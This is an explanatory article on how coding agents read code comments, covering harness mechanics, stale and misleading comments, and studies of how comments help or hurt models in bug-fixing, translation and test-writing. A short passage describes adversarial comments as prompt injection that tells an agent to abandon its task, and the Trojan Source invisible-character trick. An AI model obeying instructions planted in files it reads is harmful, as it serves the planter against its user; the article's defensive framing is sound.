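# How coding agents should weigh code comments against the code they describe

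## What are code comments, and how do they reach a coding agent?

A code comment is text in a source file that the compiler or interpreter ignores. Programmers write comments for one another, to summarise a stretch of code or explain why it works the way it does. Because a comment has no effect on the program, it can be false without stopping the program from compiling or running, for example when someone changes the code but not the comment above it.

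For most of the history of programming, only people read comments. Coding agents now read them too. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a software task, and it takes in comments together with the code around them. It isn't obvious how much weight the agent should give a comment, which may hold information found nowhere else in the project but may also be years out of date or deliberately misleading.

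Suppose an online shop's code contains this function:

```python
def allowed_discount(rate):
    # never more than 50%
    return min(rate, 0.60)
```

The built-in `min` returns the smaller of its two arguments, so it reduces a request for a 70% discount to 60% and leaves a request for 55% unchanged. According to the comment, neither should exceed 50%. Either somebody raised the limit without updating the comment, or the limit is still 50% and the code has a bug that costs the shop money. The three lines are equally consistent with both explanations.

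### What the compiler discards and the model keeps

A compiler or interpreter first runs a lexer, which splits the characters of a file into tokens, the smallest units of the language's grammar, and separates comments from code. The Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter defines a comment as everything from a hash sign (outside a string) to the end of the line, and adds that the syntax ignores it. For the last line of the function above, the lexer produces one token for the increase in indentation, seven for the visible text (`return`, `min`, the opening bracket, `rate`, the comma, `0.60` and the closing bracket) and one for the end of the line. It produces none for the comment line, so the parser, which works out the function's structure, never receives the 50% figure.

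Docstrings and directive comments differ somewhat from ordinary comments. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), the Python community's conventions for documentation, defines a docstring as a string that is the first statement of a module, class, function or method. Python keeps it at run time as `__doc__` so that help systems can display it. A docstring therefore survives the lexer, but it is still prose about the code and doesn't affect what the function computes unless some program reads it, so it raises the same problem for an agent as any other comment.

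A directive comment gives an instruction to a tool. Many projects contain comments that switch off a particular warning from a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. Python's interpreter also uses one kind of directive comment. If a comment in the first two lines of a file matches a set pattern, the interpreter decodes the whole file using the character encoding named in the comment. An agent that deletes such a comment as clutter can change how the file loads.

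A language model has no stage that discards comments, as a lexer does. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) explain that a lexer always splits `x+1` into the same three tokens because the grammar requires it, whereas a model's tokenizer splits text according to how often character sequences occur in a large mixture of prose and code. The words "never more than 50%" become tokens like any others and sit in the model's input beside the tokens for `min(rate, 0.60)`. The hash sign is there too, so a model can learn what a comment is, but no mechanism sets the comment aside. Even edits with far less content than a comment can affect the result. Li and colleagues changed only spacing and naming style, leaving each program's behaviour the same, and the best model they tested still changed its prediction in 6.09% of the affected cases.

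### One task from request to final message

An agent consists of a model and the software that runs it, which Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Harness Engineering*. The harness decides what text the model receives, runs the commands it requests, and returns the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases which blend together. Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to add a loyalty discount for returning customers.

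The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent: a message about which folders and network connections the agent may use, then the user's standing instructions, then the current directory and shell, and last the request itself. Each message has a role that determines how much weight the model should give its content. The standing instructions include the project's instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md where developers record how to build the project and which conventions to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that both Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code put this file in a user message before the task. At this point, the prompt contains no source code or comments unless the developer pasted some into the request.

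Next the model has to find the relevant code. The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined rely on text search, file-name patterns, parsers and Markdown files that the harness picks up automatically. None looks up code by similarity of meaning. Plain text search matches comments as well as code, so comments affect which files an agent opens. In the shop's project, a search for "50%" would find the comment, and a search for "0.60" would find the line below it. If the search printed only matching lines, the model would see only one side of the disagreement.

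The model then opens the file. In Bolin's account, it does this by requesting a command, such as `cat` followed by a file name. The harness runs the command, appends the resulting text to the prompt as the output of a tool call, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Most comments reach the model at this point, as tool output in one block with the code. Xu and Wu show that Claude Code delivers source files in the same way. The channel has some importance because developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of tool output, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy.

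Agents take in a lot of text this way. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, counted the tokens that a small agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on a standard set of real bug reports. Reading and searching files accounted for 76.1% of the tokens, running programs for 12.1%, and editing for 11.8%. Commands that read or search files often return whole files or large blocks, so the model receives many comments it wasn't looking for. Each new prompt repeats the previous one and adds to it, so a comment read in the second minute of a task is still in the input in the twentieth, unless the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a summary. The summary may omit the comment or reword it.

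Once the model has read the file, it can edit it. Barbaste and colleagues describe Claude Code's editing tool as replacing one exact string in the file with another. To raise the discount cap to 70%, a model would need to quote only `min(rate, 0.60)` and supply the new version. The comment one line up would stay as it was and would now be false, a mistake that a person in a hurry could make just as easily.

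Models also write comments, which become part of the context for the code they write next. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, measured how much models comment when solving programming-contest problems. Comments made up 0.1% of one model's output and 71.4% of another's, although the two solved almost the same share of the problems. Once an agent saves such a comment to a file, in later sessions the agent reads it as tool output, with no sign of who wrote it unless it checks the file's history.

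Finally, the agent runs the tests, reads their output, perhaps edits again, and sends the developer a message. Comments don't affect the test results, because the interpreter ignores them. If the shop's tests try discounts of 10% and 30%, they pass whether the right limit is 50% or 60%, and the agent can finish the task with no reason to notice the conflict.

### What a comment may be doing

Comments serve different purposes, and a comment's purpose affects how an agent could confirm it. Five purposes matter most when deciding how much to trust a comment.

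| What the comment does | Example from a shop's code |
|---|---|
| Restates the code | "Sort the orders by date" |
| Gives a reason | "Sort first, because the tax service rejects orders out of sequence" |
| States a contract that the code does not enforce | "Call this only after locking the basket" |
| Asserts that someone or something has made a check | "Safe: the checkout form has already validated the rate" |
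| Gives an order | "Do not change this without asking the finance team" |

Research on comments has long distinguished restating code from explaining it, and Pan and colleagues use this distinction to sort the comments that models write. Their example of a restatement is a comment about sorting an array, placed above the line that sorts it. Their example of a reason is a comment that recommends dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to its parts) because the subproblems repeat. An agent can check a restatement against the next line of code, but a reason often refers to something outside the file, such as the behaviour of the tax service.

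Docstrings mainly describe contracts. Goodger and van Rossum ask for a function's docstring to cover its arguments, return value and side effects, the errors it may raise, and any restrictions on when other code may call it. Python does not enforce the restrictions in a docstring. A function documented as needing a lock will still run without it, and may work most of the time. A comment that marks something as already checked is even riskier for a reader in a hurry, because it makes a second check look unnecessary.

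Orders can be hard to recognise. By convention, a Python docstring describes a function in the imperative ("Return the pathname", not "Returns the pathname"), so an agent that took every imperative as a command would misread ordinary documentation. Xu and Wu point out that a line in an instruction file such as "Use print() for progress messages" has the form of a command but may only record what the code looked like when the line was written. They separate rules like "Run the tests before you commit", which an agent should follow, from descriptions of the code, which it can check against the code.

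The wording of "Never more than 50%" fits several rows of the table. If the comment restates the line below it, the comment is wrong. But it could also be a contract promising the rest of the program that no discount will exceed half the price, or an order from the finance department to whoever edits the function next. In either case, the code needs correcting.

### Stale, misleading and adversarial comments

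A code-comment inconsistency is a disagreement between what a comment claims and what the code does, whichever of the two is wrong. A misleading comment gives a false account of the code, whatever the reason. Its writer may have misunderstood the code, or copied the comment from another function and forgotten to adapt it. A stale comment is a misleading comment that was true when written but became false when the code changed. If the shop raised its limit from 50% to 60%, the discount comment is stale.

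If the shop did not raise its limit, the comment is wrong about what the function does but right about what it should do. It would mislead a developer who wants to know what customers are getting today, but a developer who wants to repair the function would be mistaken to ignore it.

An adversarial comment is written to deceive or redirect whoever reads it. It is usually false, such as an assurance of safety above code the writer knows is unsafe. But a comment telling an agent to abandon its task and do something else may make no claim about the code at all. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for a model in material it reads. An agent might catch a stale comment by comparing it with the code, but that check would not catch an instruction that makes no claim about the code.

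### Three policies

Researchers and developers have taken three broad positions on what a model should do with comments, though supporters of each usually worry about a different danger.

One position is that agents should trust comments because they help. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) describes comments as useful auxiliary signals, and reports that models trained on code with comments did roughly two to three times better at fixing bugs when the test code had comments too. Pan and colleagues gave four small models the opening comments from stronger models' solutions. Where those solutions were correct, the small models' success rate rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. But the gain disappeared when the researchers changed one detail in a correct set of comments, such as the name of the algorithm, and comments from a different problem lowered the success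 rate by 20.8 points. Both papers treat comments as too valuable to discard, but neither recommends believing every one. In the shop, an agent that trusted the comment would take 50% as the limit and might well change the code to match.

A second position is that agents should check comments against the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* that when comments or names conflict with the code, nobody can assume either source is authoritative without outside validation. They call for tools that flag such conflicts. Xu and Wu want model makers to train models to compare descriptions of the code with the code itself. In the discount function, an agent can see that 50% and 60% differ, but to learn which figure is right it would have to look beyond the function, perhaps by reading the project's history or asking the developer.

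The third position is to treat comments as untrusted input. It addresses their authority more than their accuracy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, gives tool output no authority of its own, as Xu and Wu note. The aim is to stop text hidden in a web page or file from redirecting the agent. Security researchers had a related reason to be suspicious before coding agents were common. The 2021 Trojan Source disclosure showed that invisible characters in comments and elsewhere could make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code a compiler reads. Under this policy, an agent may still use a comment as information about the program but does not follow it as an instruction. The "never" in the discount comment would not bind the agent, but the policy doesn't settle whether the agent should believe the 50%.

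## How often are comments wrong, and what harm do they do?

How much checking an agent should do depends partly on how many comments are false. Nobody has a figure for software in general. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, mostly from version histories, which are the records of commits (saved sets of changes) that tools such as Git keep. A history shows whether a programmer who edited some code also edited its comment, but not whether the comment needed editing.

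### Code changes that leave the comment alone

*On the relationship between comment update practices and Software Bugs* (Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues, 2012) studied the histories of three open-source projects, FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse. It classed a change as consistent if it touched both the code and its comment, and as inconsistent if it touched only one of them. According to *Relationships about commenting the code and software bugs* (2012), a blog post on the paper, inconsistent changes outnumbered consistent ones by about two to one in FreeBSD, while most in Eclipse were consistent. The blogger calls the inconsistent ones misleading comments, but the measure doesn't show whether a comment is misleading. Many code changes need no new comment, as *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) points out. A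 change to the code that also corrects only the comment's grammar counts as consistent, even if the comment is now false.

Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, examined 1,500 popular Java projects with 3.3 million commits in total. They compared the grammatical structure of each file before and after a commit, so they could tell a changed number from a changed condition. For each kind of change inside a method (a function belonging to a class), they counted how often the same commit also added, edited or deleted a comment on the method or its class. Method comments changed in 7% of cases and class comments in 13%. Between 13% and 20% of code changes therefore came with a comment change, depending on how much those two groups overlap.

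A method's comments changed along with 69% of changes to variable declarations, but only 3% of changes to literals, which are fixed values such as numbers and strings. Raising a shop's discount cap from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, is a change to a literal.

Wen and colleagues count the remaining 80% or so of code changes as chances for an error, not as actual errors, but they did find some actual errors. In bitcoinj, a programmer corrected the name of a setting in the code but left the wrong name in a comment that showed how to use it. In Apache Cordova for Android, developers reorganised a set of classes in 2012 but didn't correct their description until a year later.

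The researchers also read 500 commits whose messages suggested a comment repair, and 362 of them did change comments. In 35, the old comment had misdescribed the program's logic, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had always been wrong or had become outdated. One comment in a QR code generator had certainly never been right, because its writer had copied it from a similar line. Because the researchers looked for repairs, they could find only errors that somebody had noticed.

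An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, summarised by Wen and colleagues, started from comment changes and looked for their causes. In three projects, code changes accounted for 23%, 52% and 43% of the comment changes, and 97% of those were made in the same revision as the code change. Programmers rarely updated a comment later, so one they miss when changing the code may stay wrong for a long time.

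A change elsewhere in the project can also make a comment stale, and comparing each method with its own comment will miss that. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang et al., 2026) searched the Linux kernel's comments for names of functions that no longer exist. The kernel's 2.27 million comments mention functions 83,241 times, and the search found no matching function for 8,258 of those mentions. Some were generic names, such as "decrypt()" for any decryption routine. The paper identified 869 stale references, where the function had once existed but had since disappeared. In 60.5% of those cases, the comment and the function were in different files.

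One of these comments, from January 2010, explains a function's early exit by referring to a second function, which developers removed that April. About fifteen years later, the comment and the exit were still in the kernel, although the program could no longer reach the exit. An agent that simply deleted the stale comment would have lost a clue to dead code. Sun and colleagues sent the kernel's maintainers 75 patches for stale references, 50 of which had been accepted when the paper appeared. Instruction files can go stale in the same way.

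### Why there is no single rate

In Linux, 10% of the function mentions in comments match no function, and about 1% are confirmed stale references. The 869 stale references equal 0.04% of the total number of comments. That percentage is a poor guide to how many kernel comments are false, because fewer than 3% of them name a function in the form the search recognised, and the search couldn't detect any other kind of error.

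The studies' definitions differ even more than their units. Suppose the shop's code and comment both start at 50%, and a programmer then makes one of three edits. The table applies three studies' definitions to each edit. Radmanesh and colleagues had a language model judge whether comment and code agree. They collected only summary comments above methods, so their column applies only if the comment is moved above the function.

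| Edit | Ibrahim and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Radmanesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 60% and leave the comment | Inconsistent | No comment change | Outdated |
| Raise the limit to 60% and fix only a spelling mistake in the comment | Consistent | Comment change | Outdated |
| Rewrite the line without changing its result, and leave the comment | Inconsistent | No comment change | Normal |

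The three measures agree only on the edit that raises the limit and leaves the comment alone. The Linux kernel search would skip the comment every time, because the comment names no function. In *Suboptimal Comments in Java Projects*, Wang, He and colleagues instead study comment changes that programmers commit separately from code changes. Their "suboptimal" category includes places where a comment is missing.

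Projects and languages differ too. Wen and colleagues studied only Java, while the Linux kernel is mostly C, and Ibrahim and colleagues found opposite majorities in FreeBSD and Eclipse using the same measure. An agent can't treat a percentage from any of these studies as the probability that a particular comment is false. It could reasonably use the studies to decide which comments to check more carefully, such as those that quote a number or name a function in another file.

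### Do inconsistent comments lead to bugs?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that adding programmers' commenting habits to statistical models of future bugs improved the predictions. As Wen and colleagues describe the result, bugs became more likely when programmers departed from the usual practice in a part of the project, for example by not updating a comment where comments were always updated.

Radmanesh and colleagues tested the link more directly in eight Apache Software Foundation Java projects. They worked backwards from bug fixes to find commits that had introduced bugs, and sampled an equal number that had not. They compared each sampled commit with every commit from the previous seven days, recording each method that differed and its summary comment. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether the newer comment matched the newer code.

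Of the records with a mismatched comment, 60% belonged to a bug-introducing commit, compared with 50% of the records with a matching comment. The odds of belonging to such a commit (the number of records that did divided by the number that didn't) were 1.52 times as high for records with mismatched comments as for those with matching ones. With a wider window of 14 days, this odds ratio fell to 1.14.

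The effect is smaller than Radmanesh and colleagues suggest. They describe inconsistent changes as about 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug, but 60% is only 1.2 times 50%. Neither percentage is the risk of an ordinary commit, because the researchers chose equal numbers of commits with and without bugs. One large commit could supply many records, so the tens of thousands of records amount to far fewer independent observations.

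The results varied by project. In one, the odds ratio was 0.72, meaning that mismatched comments went with fewer bugs. For another, the paper reports 2.44, but the counts printed beside it give 0.24. A separate set of totals for the same seven days gives an overall ratio of 1.42 instead of 1.52. Despite these discrepancies, mismatched comments went with more bugs overall, but the exact size of the effect is too uncertain to carry much weight.

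Even a firm correlation between neglected comments and bugs wouldn't show that the comments caused the bugs. A programmer in a hurry may forget to update the comment and also make a mistake in the code, which would exaggerate the link. Malik, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest in *Understanding the Rationale for Updating a Function's Comment* that programmers are more likely to update the comments on complex functions. Those functions are also easier to get wrong, so complexity would tend to hide the link.

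Radmanesh and colleagues also compared the most recent week with the week before it. The ratio for the earlier week was 0.95, so the association had disappeared. They conclude that an inconsistency does most harm soon after it appears, but a few days of rushed work would produce the same pattern.

The bug may also cause the mismatch. If a programmer mistypes the shop's 50% limit as 0.60, the commit introduces a bug and the code no longer matches a comment that is still correct. GPT-3.5 would report a mismatch, and the record would count towards the link between outdated comments and bugs even though the comment had misled nobody. Such cases may be common. Radmanesh and colleagues describe a study in which Tan and colleagues found 60 mismatches in four large projects, looking only at comments about locks and function calls. The code was wrong in 33 of them and the comment in 27.

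In the same study, Tan and colleagues found more direct evidence of harm, though only from a few cases. Two outdated comments in Mozilla's code had caused new bugs, and 62 FreeBSD bug reports were about outdated or confusing comments. False comments do cause bugs, but nobody has measured how often.

### Experiments with readers

In an experiment, the researchers decide who sees which comment, so a careless programmer can't be the cause of both the bad comment and the mistake. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false), and judged whether the assertion correctly described what the function returns. Language models had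 written the assertions and most or all of the comments explaining them.

Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some added a condition, some left one out, and some did both. A further group had no comment. In one example, the assertion required a list to be sorted, to contain only items found in both input lists, and to have no duplicates. The under-specified comment left out only the requirement about duplicates.

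Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, comments didn't make them more accurate, even when the comments were exact. With under-specified comments, which were true but incomplete, accuracy was 54%, against 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Under-specified comments also raised participants' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 on a scale of 0 to 5.

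Participants always had the function's docstring in front of them, so the experiment tested the effect of an extra explanation, not the value of comments in general. They judged assertions rather than editing code. An older experiment with 48 programmers, which Wen and colleagues cite, found that people understood commented code better than uncommented code.

In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 20 computer science students as they read 12 short Java programs and wrote down what each would print. Each student saw each program either with or without comments. The effect of comments on performance ranged from a 30% decrease to a 34% increase, depending on the program. At most 20 students read each program, split between the two versions, so a few individuals could account for some of that spread.

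The students rated the comments as helpful, even for programs where their results were no better. They mostly read the code first and then the comments, which took up to 23% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot). In a follow-up to the assertion experiment, ten people thought aloud while they worked, and in 31 of 50 responses they began with the docstring or comment and then checked it against the code. The reading order may differ because the students had to work out what a program prints, which requires following the code.

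The eye-tracking experiment varied whether comments were present but not whether they were true, so it can't measure the harm from a false comment. It does show that even relevant comments don't reliably help. Neither experiment tested a situation like that of the discount function, where a programmer repairs code with a comment that gives the wrong limit.

### Do comments written by language models change the picture?

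It is hard to tell how many comments in existing projects were written by models. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight detectors of machine-written text on eight open-source projects for *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, using a snapshot from each October between 2021 and 2025. The share of comments that the detectors flagged stayed roughly level in most projects.

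The detectors make too many errors to show whether programmers' use of models for comments has also stayed level. On a set of comments of known origin, the detector with the best overall score wrongly flagged 71 of 225 human comments as model-written and missed 149 of 702 from models. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the high rates in the early years as evidence of real use.

In a project called Zap, three detectors of machine-written text flagged nearly every comment. Ji and colleagues sorted a sample of the flagged comments by hand and found that 71.5% were licence notices, authorship lines and similar text. People copy these from file to file, and detectors tend to classify predictable wording as machine-written. The true share of machine-written comments would also depend on which models a project's developers use, because models differ widely in how much they comment. Ji and colleagues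 did not check whether the flagged comments were accurate, but other researchers have studied comment accuracy by running tests.

Agents might also change how quickly comments go stale. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from agents with 6,618 from people. Of the functions and classes that agents added, 7.33% were later removed, compared with 4.10% of those that people added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' additions and 34 days for people's. Faster turnover could leave more comments referring to functions that no longer exist, as some do in the Linux kernel. But whoever deletes a function usually deletes its comment too, and other programmers have little time to mention a function elsewhere if it lasts only three days. Pham and Ghaleb did not measure comments, so the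 net effect is unknown.

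## What do comments tell an agent that the code does not?

Code shows what a program does, but often not what its author meant it to do, why it works that way, or which parts of its behaviour other code may rely on. A comment can record all of these things, and is sometimes the project's only record of them.

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* gives the example of a Python line, `return sorted(list)`. Python sorts capital letters ahead of lower-case ones, so "Zebra" comes before "apple". That is a bug only if the programmer wanted to ignore case, which an agent can't tell from the line itself. Another example in the paper is a function that averages a column of figures and crashes on empty cells. The obvious repair is to skip them, but if they should count as zero, the repaired function returns a wrong average without any error message. A comment on how to treat empty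 cells would prevent this mistake.

The paper's experiment, in which comments made bug-fixing up to three times as accurate, tested this argument under favorable conditions. Fewer than 20% of the methods in its data had comments, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new ones from the repaired code. Because these comments described the corrected code, the result shows what ideal documentation could add. An agent should not expect as much from the comments in an ordinary project.

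### An early test found more harm than help

In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write tests for 164 short Python functions. A test passed if the model had correctly predicted what the function would return. With no comments, 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests and 78.5% of GPT-4's passed. Adding each function's own documentation made no significant difference, but adding documentation from a different function cut the pass rates to 22.1% and 68.1%.

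This asymmetry is a reason not to trust every comment. Suppose a correct comment raises an agent's success rate by G points and a wrong one lowers it by L. If a share q of comments is correct, trusting them all raises the success rate on average only when qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L). If G is close to zero, this threshold is close to 100%, and even a few false comments would make it better to delete every comment before the model sees the code.

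But the experiment was likely to produce a small G because the functions were self-contained and correct, so their documentation mostly repeated what a careful reader could work out from the code. A description of an unrelated function is also a much cruder error than a stale number. Later studies have tested comments that contain information missing from the code.

### Contracts that the code does not enforce

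Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote three small codebases by hand, each with a contract that appeared only in an accompanying description. One was an access-control system, which checks a list of rules to decide whether to allow a request. Its existing method applied the first rule that matched. Under the contract, rules had priorities, and when two had equal priority, a rule denying access overrode one allowing it. The agent had to add a method that followed the contract regardless of the order of the rules.

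Flash-lite, a small Gemini model, failed all three attempts on each codebase when it had only the code, and succeeded in all three when it also had the description. When a description restated readable code, including a real source file of 423 lines, the model succeeded every time with or without it. The researchers designed the contracts to be impossible to infer from the code, so these results show that a description can help, but not how often real projects need one.

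They also tried OpenWiki, a tool that generates documentation for coding agents. It correctly reported that the access-control system took rules in the order given and ignored priority. Flash-lite failed all four attempts with that documentation, as it did with no documentation, but succeeded four times with the handwritten description. A tool that documented the shop's discount function in the same way would write that discounts stop at 60%. That would match the code, but if the real limit is 50%, the documentation would present the bug as the intended rule.

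*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar pattern when models wrote docstrings for buggy functions and then wrote tests from those docstrings. Two people classified the docstrings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The table shows how many of the resulting test suites detected the bug and how many were misled by it.

| What the docstring did | Gemini: detected | Gemini: misled | Qwen: detected | Qwen: misled |
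|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the correct behaviour | 80 of 198 | 13 of 198 | 55 of 151 | 11 of 151 |
| Repeated the bug | 6 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 14 of 66 | 23 of 66 |
| Did neither | 14 of 72 | 6 of 72 | 17 of 101 | 6 of 101 |

Some of the difference may come from the functions themselves. When a function's purpose is obvious, a model can more easily work out the correct behaviour and find the bug.

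A docstring can also agree with the code and still leave out most of what a reader needs. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) describes a function whose whole docstring is "Soft breaks", although the function changes settings that other functions use later. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which documentation is equivalent to code if a model can rebuild the code from the documentation and the rest of the file. The paper's tool rewrites a docstring until the rebuilt code matches, and it succeeded for 53.4% of the functions tried. A model that saw these docstrings but not the function bodies predicted outputs 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately than with human-written docstrings or those from a simpler tool. But a docstring that meets this standard also reproduces the function's bugs, so the added detail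 doesn't necessarily tell a reader what the function was meant to do.

The most useful comments are therefore the hardest to check. The code contained no trace of the access-control contract, which made the comment stating it valuable but also meant that an agent couldn't confirm it by reading the code.

### When the agent can already read the source

Arman and Molybog then tested descriptions on real bug reports. They first removed the file that needed repair and asked the model to write a complete replacement. Across 11 files, the model passed 8% of the tests with the bug report alone, 21% with an ordinary description, and 71% with a description from a prompt they had optimised for the purpose.

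The advantage disappeared when the file was available. On 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 33 with the bug report alone, 29 with an added description of about eighty words, and 30 with notes from related past tasks. Chance could explain those differences. In a smaller test on 15 tasks from Django, a web framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved nine with no description, eight with a short one, and four with a full one. The researchers suggest that a full description makes the model more likely to rewrite a file it could have repaired with a small edit.

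They say a control run confirmed that their method could detect a real improvement. But in that run, the agent resolved 15 of 29 tasks with added notes and 14 without them. They dismiss another one-task gap as indistinguishable from zero, so their tests could have missed a modest benefit.

The descriptions also left out information that the code doesn't contain, which is the strongest reason to have comments. A model wrote the descriptions from the source file alone, and the optimised prompt told it to avoid design rationale. The result is good evidence that restating a readable file doesn't help an agent repair it, but it doesn't show whether a comment helps when it records a tax service's undocumented rule or a limit set by the finance department.

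*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar result for writing whole classes. Docstrings gave a statistically significant improvement for only two of seven models, and the effect was negligible for both. They made no difference for most classes but a large difference for a few. We would expect this if most docstrings repeat information the model can get elsewhere and a few supply something it needs.

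### Accurate comments can help or hurt a translation

Comments that restate code can still help, especially with weaker models. For *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026) collected 1,100 programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Python and had three models add comments. They then compared more than 80,000 translations with and without the comments. A translation counted as successful if it compiled, ran and passed every test.

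A Python program turned each odd number in a list into 1 and each even number into 0. If the total was 1, it printed the position of the odd number, and otherwise it printed the position of the first even one. IBM's Granite model translated this into Java incorrectly. Its version searched for an odd number, but if it found one at the start of the list, it acted as if there were none. After GPT-4o-mini added comments explaining that the program was checking for exactly one odd number, Granite's translation counted the odd numbers and passed all the tests. The comments added no information that wasn't already in the code, but they stated explicitly what a total of 1 meant.

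In another case, a Java program printed rows of zeros and ones, and CodeLlama translated it correctly into C++. GPT-4o-mini then added comments that called the output a "grid". With those comments in the input, CodeLlama created a variable called `grid` with room for 100 rows and 100 columns, and the program failed on anything larger. The comments were true, so checking them against the code would have found nothing wrong.

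Across the whole study, the change in success rate ranged from a 90% fall to a 435% rise. The extremes come from low starting points. The largest rise was from 10% to about 54%, and one of the 90% falls was from ten successful translations to one. Results also depended on which model wrote the comments. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 successfully translated 129 of 250 Python programs into Java without comments, 224 with GPT-4o-mini's comments, and 113 with its own.

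In a separate set of 200 Java programs, the original authors' comments helped three of the five translating models and hurt two, while GPT-4o-mini's shorter comments helped all five. Gupta and colleagues conclude that brief descriptions are most useful and that warnings and explanations may be noise. This may not hold for other tasks, because a translator has to preserve what a program already does, mistakes included, and so has little use for what the author intended. The original comments also averaged 19 words, against about five for GPT-4o-mini's, so the comments' purpose may not explain the difference in results.

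Models also differ in how they use comments. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) found patterns inside three language models that distinguished commented code from uncommented code. Altering a model's internal activity, with the text unchanged, could make it process code as if comments were present or absent. Suppressing the pattern for Javadocs, Java's equivalent of docstrings, raised a general-purpose model's success at translating Java into Python by 67% but lowered the success of a model specialised for code. Only 12 programs in the translation sample had Javadocs, so a few programs could account for either change.

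### Comments that come before the code

Pan and colleagues gave small models the opening comments from stronger models' solutions, and their results provide another estimate of G and L. Correct comments produced a gain of 17.2 points, and comments on a different problem produced a loss of 20.8 points. These figures give a threshold of about 55%, far below the near-100% implied by Macke and Doyle's results. A single wrong detail only cancelled the gain, so the threshold would be close to zero if we counted only errors of that kind.

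Neither threshold is a safe rule for a real project. The comments in this experiment outlined a solution the model had yet to write, whereas most comments an agent reads describe existing code. A benchmark also counts every failure equally, but a false comment about access rights could do damage that far outweighs the effort a true one saves. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea, suggested by the 2024 results, that a correct comment offers almost nothing.

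It also shows that the information in the comments matters more than their form. Shuffling the lines of correct comments preserved 68% of the gain, which suggests that the models used them as separate hints rather than as a step-by-step argument. When the small models were asked to write their own comments, they recovered at most 24% of the gain. Comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, but those problems were so hard that the small models nearly always failed with or without comments. In larger Java projects, correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

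Pan and colleagues also checked whether models that explain their choices do better than models that describe their code. They found some sign of this, but it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for running several tests. An agent therefore has little reason to trust a comment more when it contains the word "because".

### Comments and documents in agents' everyday work

Even a useless comment takes up space in the model's input. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. They ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. It passed about as many tests on both, but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the tidier code.

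Tidying had also changed the number of comments, so the researchers evened out the counts in four of the pairs. They removed section banners, paraphrases of the next line and long docstrings on internal functions, and restored some docstrings that were missing from one version. In the pair with the largest gap, the tidier version started with 8,205 more lines of comments. Before the change, the agent read 1.2% more tokens on that version than on the untidy one, and afterwards it read 18% fewer. Part of that drop came from shorter files, but a 13% advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for length. In the two pairs that already had similar numbers of comments, the results barely changed.

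So the saving on tidier code did not come from its comments, and redundant comments may have hidden some of it. The exact percentages are uncertain because each task was run only five times on each version, and costs often more than doubled between identical runs. The test measured how a large volume of comments affects cost, not the value of any one comment. Trivedi and Schmitt point out that a one-line comment with an instruction to keep a function in sync with another file could change which files an agent opens.

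In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied how agents used documents in 557 real coding sessions. Of 3,033 times an agent searched, read or changed a document, 60.5% involved instruction files or the agents' own working notes, and only 1.3% involved API reference pages. Agents turned to documents on their own initiative 70.2% of the time and in response to a failure 7.5% of the time.

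The researchers identified documents by file path, so they could not tell when agents read docstrings or other comments inside source files. Agents may see those comments more often than they see separate documents. After a failed test, build or command, agents' first step was to read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5.4%, and an agent that opens a source file normally sees its comments too.

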